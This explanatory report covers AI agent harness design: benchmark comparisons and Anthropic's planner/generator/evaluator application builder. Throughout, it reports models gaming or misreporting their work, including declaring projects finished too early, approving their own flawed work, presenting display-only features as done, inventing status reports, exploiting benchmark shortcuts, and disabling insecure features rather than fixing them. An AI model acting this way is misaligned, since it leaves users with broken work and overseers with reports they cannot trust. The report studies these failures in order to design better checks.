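Wang and colleagues therefore tried the final harnesses on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. Both models' averages rose by 3.1 points. The number of tasks solved in all four runs rose by six for DeepSeek but only by one for GPT-6 Sol. The paper's main table gives DeepSeek a larger average gain of 7.3 points, but that figure comes from an earlier version of the harness that happened to do better on this second benchmark. Each model also did worse with the harness developed for the other one.

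A model can have nearly the same average score in two harnesses but solve tasks less consistently in one of them. When Wang and colleagues ran GPT-6 Sol on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in the harness from *Agentic Harness Engineering*, it averaged 78.1%, almost the same as its 78.7% in Terminus-2. But it solved 60.7% of the tasks every time, compared with 68.5% in Terminus-2, a difference of seven tasks.

### Hazards of comparing harnesses

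A model may do best in the harness its developer trained it in because of that training, not because the harness is better. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a test of long workflows in several languages, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 92.3% in Anthropic's Claude Code and 69.8% in OpenAI's Codex. Training is a plausible explanation, but Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B also did best in Claude Code. On Terminal-Bench 2, Claude Opus 4.6 did worse in Claude Code than in any of the nine other harnesses Lee and colleagues list.

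These results show that a harness ranking based on one model may not hold for another, though they don't isolate the effect of training. *Blind Spots* (2026) gives another example, in which Terminus-2 was the best of four harnesses for GLM-5.2 and the worst for the much smaller Tmax-9B.

Budgets also complicate the comparison. The complete NanoHarness made 2.3 times as many tool calls as Mini-SWE-Agent with Qwen and 1.8 times as many with DeepSeek, so some of its gain may come from doing more work. A time limit can also favour one setting. In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, the gain for GPT-5.4 fell from 7.3 points to 2.3 when the model reasoned for longer. Lin and colleagues attribute this partly to runs that exceeded the one-hour limit and so counted as failures. But more computation doesn't guarantee a better result. On one task in *LongHarness Bench*, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 44% without a harness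 and 0% in OpenCode.

Automatic improvement adds the risk of tuning the harness to the test tasks. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, measured this risk and the effect of extra computation together. They divide the gain of an improved harness into three parts:

gain = *O* + *T* + *G*.

*O* is the drop in score from disabling shortcuts that work only on the benchmark. *T* is the gain from giving the original harness as much computation as the improved one uses, for example by running it several times and taking a majority vote. *G* is the rest of the improved harness's gain, and is an upper limit on how much of that gain might carry over to other tasks.

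They applied this to 25 combinations of model, benchmark and improvement method, 21 of which had a statistically significant gain. On average, shortcuts accounted for 54% of the gain and extra computation for 14%, leaving at most 32% for real improvement. In the most extreme case, the improved harness for a very small Qwen model had become a 503-line program with a list of where objects usually are, and it solved every household task in the ALFWorld sample without calling the model.

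The method from *Agentic Harness Engineering* was among those tested, with Claude Opus 4.8. It gained nothing on SWE-bench Verified and 48.6 points on a set of mathematics questions, but Ding and colleagues attribute that entire gain to shortcuts.

The usual protection is to hold some tasks back. *Self-Harness* (2026) reports that automatic edits raised success on held-out tasks in all nine combinations of model and benchmark it tried, with the tools and budget fixed. But Ding and colleagues warn that held-out tasks from the same benchmark can contain the same exploitable patterns. Searching for shortcuts doesn't catch every problem either. For two Qwen models on SWE-bench Verified, Ding and colleagues found no shortcuts and no benefit from extra computation, so the whole gain looked real. But both revised harnesses did worse than the originals on held-out tasks.

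## Removing parts of a harness as models improve: Anthropic's application builder

Comparing harnesses on a fixed model shows what each part adds for that model, but not whether the next model will still need it. Between November 2025 and March 2026, engineers at Anthropic built a harness that writes whole web applications, then removed parts of it as new Claude models arrived.

### A list of features marked as failing

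Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) begins with two failures. When asked to build a copy of claude.ai, the company's chat website, Claude tended to attempt everything at once. It often ran out of context with a feature half built, and in the next session it had to guess what had happened. Later in a project, Claude would start a new session, see that much of the application already worked, and declare the job done. Compaction alone did not solve these problems, even with Opus 4.5, one of the strongest coding models of the time.

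To fix this, Anthropic split the work between an initialiser and a series of coding sessions. The initialiser runs once and expands the user's request into a list of features, each with steps for testing it and a flag that marks it as not yet passing. For the claude.ai copy, the list had more than 200 entries. The initialiser also writes a start-up script and a progress file, and makes the first Git commit.

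Two Anthropic engineers, Prabaker and Wilson (2026), in *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, describe what each later session does:

1. It reads the progress file.
2. It starts the application and checks that the basics work.
3. It picks one feature that does not pass.
4. It builds the feature and tries it in a browser.
5. If the feature works, it commits the code and marks the feature as passing.
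6. It leaves the remaining features to a new session with a fresh context.

Working on one feature at a time keeps the agent from attempting too much in a session. The feature list guards against declaring the project finished too early, because an agent that finds a working application can also see from the list which features still fail.

This list keeps task state outside the model's context, but it has no independent gate, because the agent that builds a feature also tests it and changes the flag. The engineers stored the list as JSON, a structured data format, because Claude was less likely to overwrite it than a Markdown file. An example in Anthropic's *Claude 4 best practices* includes a note telling the next session not to remove tests. Both measures make damage to the record less likely but don't prevent it.

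### Planner, generator and evaluator

*Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, March 2026) describes a successor with three agents. A planner turns a request of one to four sentences into a product specification, a generator writes the application, and an evaluator tests it.

Rajasekaran told the planner to be ambitious about what the product should do but to leave out detailed technical decisions. An error in one of those decisions would spread into everything built on it. Wilson reports that the older harness had this problem. Its initialiser could list hundreds of features, and later sessions had to carry out its mistaken design decisions. The new planner specifies what the other agents must deliver and lets them choose the method. The harness repeatedly gives the specification to the other two agents, but the planner does not revise it.

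A high-level specification doesn't define when a piece of work is finished, so the generator and the evaluator agree on criteria before each sprint, a stretch of work on one feature. The generator proposes what it will build and how to test it. The evaluator can object that the scope is too large, the tests are too weak or an unusual case is missing. They exchange files until they agree, and then the generator starts writing code. The sprint for one level editor had 27 criteria.

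In LongHorizon-Harness, the manager writes the contract without input from the executor. In Anthropic's application builder, the agent that does the work helps write its own test. This brings in knowledge of the code, but the agent could also make the test too easy, and only the evaluator's objections guard against that.

After the sprint, the evaluator uses Playwright, a tool for controlling a browser, to click through the running application as a user would. It also tests the server and the database, then scores product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. The sprint fails if any score is below the minimum. The evaluator doesn't see the generator's reasoning. Prabaker and Wilson explain that the team tried sharing that reasoning but preferred a structured handoff, because the generator's misplaced confidence can influence the evaluator.

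### A lenient judge

Rajasekaran separated the two roles because agents confidently praise their own work even when a person can see it is mediocre. Even with the roles separated, early evaluators found real faults but then dismissed them as minor and approved the work. They also tested superficially and missed subtler bugs.

He corrected this by reading the evaluator's logs, finding cases where its judgement differed from his, and rewriting its instructions. He needed several rounds before he found the grading reasonable. In his experience, making a separate critic sceptical is far easier than making a builder critical of its own work. The evaluator still needed a person to make it strict, and he tuned it to his own standards before judging the finished applications himself.

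His earlier experiments with web page design suggest that some of the improvement came from telling the generator what counted as good, in addition to the evaluator's checks. He gave the generator and the evaluator the same written criteria for good design. Even the first drafts, which the evaluator had not yet seen, were noticeably better than drafts made without the criteria. Scores generally rose over the 5 to 15 rounds of feedback, but he regularly preferred a middle version to the last one.

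### A game maker for $9 or $200

Rajasekaran compared the new harness with a single agent, both running Opus 4.5. The one-sentence request was for a retro video game maker with a level editor, a sprite editor for drawing characters and objects, and a mode for playing the finished games. *Harness design for long-running application development* gives the times and costs.

| Set-up | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
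| Single agent | 20 minutes | $9 |
| Planner, generator and evaluator | 6 hours | $200 |

The single agent's program looked plausible until Rajasekaran tried to play a game. The characters appeared on the screen but did not respond to the keyboard, because the code that defined them had no working connection to the code that ran the game.

The harness cost 22 times as much and produced a game he could play, though his character sank into a platform and later got stuck behind a wall too high to jump. The planner had turned the sentence into 16 features across ten sprints, including sound, animation and an AI assistant for designing levels. The evaluator described faults precisely enough for them to be fixed directly. For example, a tool for filling a rectangle placed tiles only where the user started and stopped dragging. Another fault was in how the server matched web addresses. Prabaker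 says the unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately, had not caught it.

This was one run of each set-up, and the person who built the harness judged both. The budgets were also very unequal. For $200, the single agent could have made 22 attempts. If only one attempt in ten produced a playable game, the chance of getting at least one would be

1 − 0.9^22 ≈ 90%.

Someone would still have to play all 22 games to find it, and the games would probably have fewer features than the harness's version. The comparison shows that the single agent needed something more, but it doesn't show whether that was a planner, sprints, or just more attempts and a tester.

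Prabaker and Wilson present the harness as an expensive experiment, not the normal way to build an application. Wilson adds that the complete pattern mainly suits new projects unless a team thoroughly tests and adapts it. When asked about production use, Prabaker did not name an internal tool that the harness had built from start to finish.

### What came out, and in what order

| Part | November 2025, mainly Sonnet 4.5 | March 2026, Opus 4.5 | March 2026, Opus 4.6 |
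|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the product | Initialiser's feature list | Planner's specification | Planner's specification |
| Context | Reset between sessions | One session with compaction | One session with compaction |
| Unit of work | One feature per session | One feature per sprint | Continuous build |
| Testing | By the coding agent | By the evaluator after each sprint | By the evaluator after the whole build |

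Rajasekaran first removed the context resets. Sonnet 4.5 had needed them because it started to wrap up its work as it approached what it treated as the limit of its context window, a behavior the engineers call context anxiety. Resets stopped this where compaction had not, but they used extra tokens and added delay. Opus 4.5 largely stopped behaving this way, so Rajasekaran ran the whole build as one session.

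Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) calls the old resets "dead weight". It also reports scores on BrowseComp, a test of web research, for three models that summarised their own history in the same set-up. Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% regardless of its compaction budget, while Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. Better summaries probably helped, but the newer models may also have been better at research.

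Anthropic's staff differ on when resets stopped being necessary. Prabaker said in the talk that Opus 4.5 had context anxiety and Opus 4.6 did not, while Rajasekaran and *Agent Harness Design* place its disappearance one generation earlier. None of these sources reports measurements of how often each model stopped early, which could settle the question.

Rajasekaran's first attempt at a simpler harness cut many parts at once and added some new ideas. The results got worse, and he couldn't tell which parts had mattered. He then removed one part at a time. Opus 4.6 came out while he was doing this, and he dropped the sprints, expecting the new model to keep a long build coherent without them. He also moved the evaluator to the end of the build.

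Anthropic kept the planner because, without it, the generator started building before specifying the work and produced an application with fewer features. This is good evidence that the planner makes the application larger, as it is instructed to do, but weaker evidence that the generator needs help ordering its steps or keeping track of them. A user who supplied a detailed specification might not need the planner.

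Rajasekaran reports one finished application built by Opus 4.5 with sprints and a different product built by Opus 4.6 without them. To separate the effect of changing the model from the effect of removing sprints, he would have had to run both models on the same task, with and without sprints.

### What the evaluator still caught

The second product was a digital audio workstation, a program for composing, recording and mixing music. The request was again a single sentence. The run took 3 hours and 50 minutes and cost $124.70.

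| Phase | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | 4.7 minutes | $0.46 |
| First build | 2 hours 7 minutes | $71.08 |
| First evaluation | 8.8 minutes | $3.24 |
| Second build | 1 hour 2 minutes | $36.89 |
| Second evaluation | 6.8 minutes | $3.09 |
| Third build | 10.9 minutes | $5.88 |
| Third evaluation | 9.6 minutes | $4.06 |

The generator worked coherently for more than two hours without sprints, but several central features in its first build were display-only. The evaluator reported that users could not move recorded clips along the timeline and that the instruments had no control panels. After the second build, it found that the record button switched on and off without capturing sound, and that users still could not split a clip.

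These were smaller errors of the same kind as the premature claims of completion in November. Opus 4.6 could keep a long project coherent but still presented unfinished features as finished.

The three evaluations cost $10.39, or 8% of the total. Adding the two builds that followed the evaluator's reports brings this to $53.16, or 43%. Most of that money therefore went to repairs, which the features would have needed anyway to work.

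The evaluator could operate the controls but could not hear the music, so no change to its instructions could have enabled it to judge how the music sounded. The people who listened thought the program was well developed but the music was poor.

### Will models absorb the harness?

The removals support a general objection to planning outside the model. The objection is that each part of a harness compensates for something the model can't yet do, so each part should eventually become unnecessary, until one session with a strong model does all the planning. Wilson describes developers finding a gap in a model's abilities, compensating for it in the harness, training the next model to close it, and then removing that part of the harness. Resets and sprints both followed this pattern within months. In the procurement test, a strong model also stopped needing directives and gates once the brief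 stated the rule clearly.

Rajasekaran replies that structure remains useful as models improve, but for harder tasks. With Opus 4.6, he found the evaluator unnecessary for work the model already did reliably, but still valuable for the parts of a build at the edge of the model's ability.

The reply is hard to refute as a general claim, because any structure that remains useful can count as having moved. A stricter version would be that, on tasks a new model can only just manage, the model does better with added structure than alone on the same budget. The game maker and the music program did not test this, because neither was compared with a single-agent run on an equal budget. The comparison of Mini-SWE-Agent and OpenCode offers some indirect support, since newer models gained more from the larger harness on open-ended work.

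Evidence from later in 2026 suggests that written instructions are the easiest part of a harness to remove as models improve. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its strongest models, with no measurable loss on its coding tests. Product Compass' *Claude Fable 5 Prompting* found that Opus 4.8's prompt had shrunk from 2,686 words to 830, or to 514 with the memory feature off. The weaker Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 still received 2,094 words.

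Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that skills written for earlier models are often too prescriptive and can make the output worse. But most of the deleted text that these sources quote was advice, such as when to write comments in code, so removing it provides little evidence about task records or independent checks.

Separate checking has lasted longer. Claude has become less lenient towards its own work, and MacDonald (2026), in *Prompts to Pipelines*, lists Opus 4.8 as about four times less likely to let its own flaws pass without comment. Yet Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026), published within a week of that model's release, still describes Claude as favouring its own findings when it judges them. It also describes Claude stopping after 35 of the 50 items in a security review, and losing constraints as one summary replaces another. The guide to Fable 5, a stronger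 model released the following week, says that verifiers with a fresh context tend to do better than self-criticism. Neither source gives figures, so the size of the remaining advantage is unknown.

An instruction may now be enough for some checks. Anthropic recommends telling Fable 5 to compare every claim of progress with a tool result before reporting it. In the company's tests, this nearly eliminated invented status reports, even on tasks designed to provoke them. However, a harness that relies only on this instruction has no protection when the model still invents a report.

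Even context anxiety has not gone completely. In very long sessions, Fable 5 occasionally offers to hand over to a new session or cuts its own work short, most often when the harness displays a countdown of the remaining tokens. Anthropic's first recommendation is to hide the countdown. Engineers once added resets to control this behaviour, but here removing part of the harness fixes it.

### Structure that the model writes itself

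By mid-2026, Claude Code could write a harness for the task at hand. Anthropic calls this a dynamic workflow. Claude writes a JavaScript program that starts sub-agents, chooses a model for each and combines their results. To rank 1,000 support tickets, for example, the program can run a tournament in which a separate agent makes each comparison. The program stores the bracket, so no model has to keep it in context. If the user interrupts the work, the program can resume where it stopped.

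Both sides are partly right. The model now designs the structure, as the objection predicts, but the structure still runs outside the model's context. Anthropic cautions that workflows can use significantly more tokens and that most ordinary coding tasks don't need a panel of five reviewers.

Agents' notes have changed in a similar way. They have remained useful, while models have got better at deciding what to put in them. Anthropic compared two models that kept notes in a folder while playing Pokémon. After 14,000 steps, Sonnet 3.5 had written 31 files, including two near-duplicates about caterpillars, and was still in the second town. At the same point, Opus 4.6 had ten files in organised folders, including lessons from its failures, and had won three gym badges.

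The clearest example of structure moving to a harder task is Spawn, an online game whose players change the world by giving instructions to an AI character. In October 2026, Willison discussed an account by Jacob Sansbury, who says a swarm of agents running Fable develops the game autonomously, using over $3 million of tokens a month. Sansbury says Fable 5 made this degree of autonomy possible. The agents also have extensive supporting infrastructure. Alerts start an agent that manages the incident, the system can reverse a faulty change in 30 seconds, and the company deliberately breaks things to test recovery.

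Spawn did not report a trial without this machinery, and a game can tolerate faults that banking software can't. But one incident shows why criteria still matter with a strong model. When the company had GPT-6 Astra apply fixes from a security review, the model made the insecure features safe by switching them off. The result would have passed a test for security holes alone, but failed criteria that also listed what players must still be able to do, like those agreed before Rajasekaran's sprints.

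Price gives operators another reason to keep a harness, because parts that the best model no longer needs may still be necessary for the model they can afford. Willison quotes the writer Drew Breunig, who argued in August 2026 that improving a harness used to feel like wasted time, because a new model would soon hide most of its problems at the same price or less. Fable was much better but much more expensive, so developers began to consider which work needed it. In July 2026, Fable 5 accounted for 8% of spending on Anthropic's models among companies in one set of billing data, compared with 28% for Opus 4.8.

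Whether a check is worth keeping also depends on what an error would cost. Let *p* be the chance of a serious error, *c* the share of such errors that the check catches, *L* the loss if one gets through and *k* the cost of the check. Ignoring correct work that the check rejects, it pays for itself when

*p* × *c* × *L* > *k*.

An evaluation of the music program cost about $3.46 on average. Suppose such a check catches 60% of serious errors, and each one it misses costs $100 to fix later. The check is worth running if the chance of a serious error is above 5.8%, and a better model's error rate could easily be lower than that. If the check is instead for a laptop order where a mistake would lose $50,000, it is worth running unless the model makes fewer than one serious error in about 8,700 orders.
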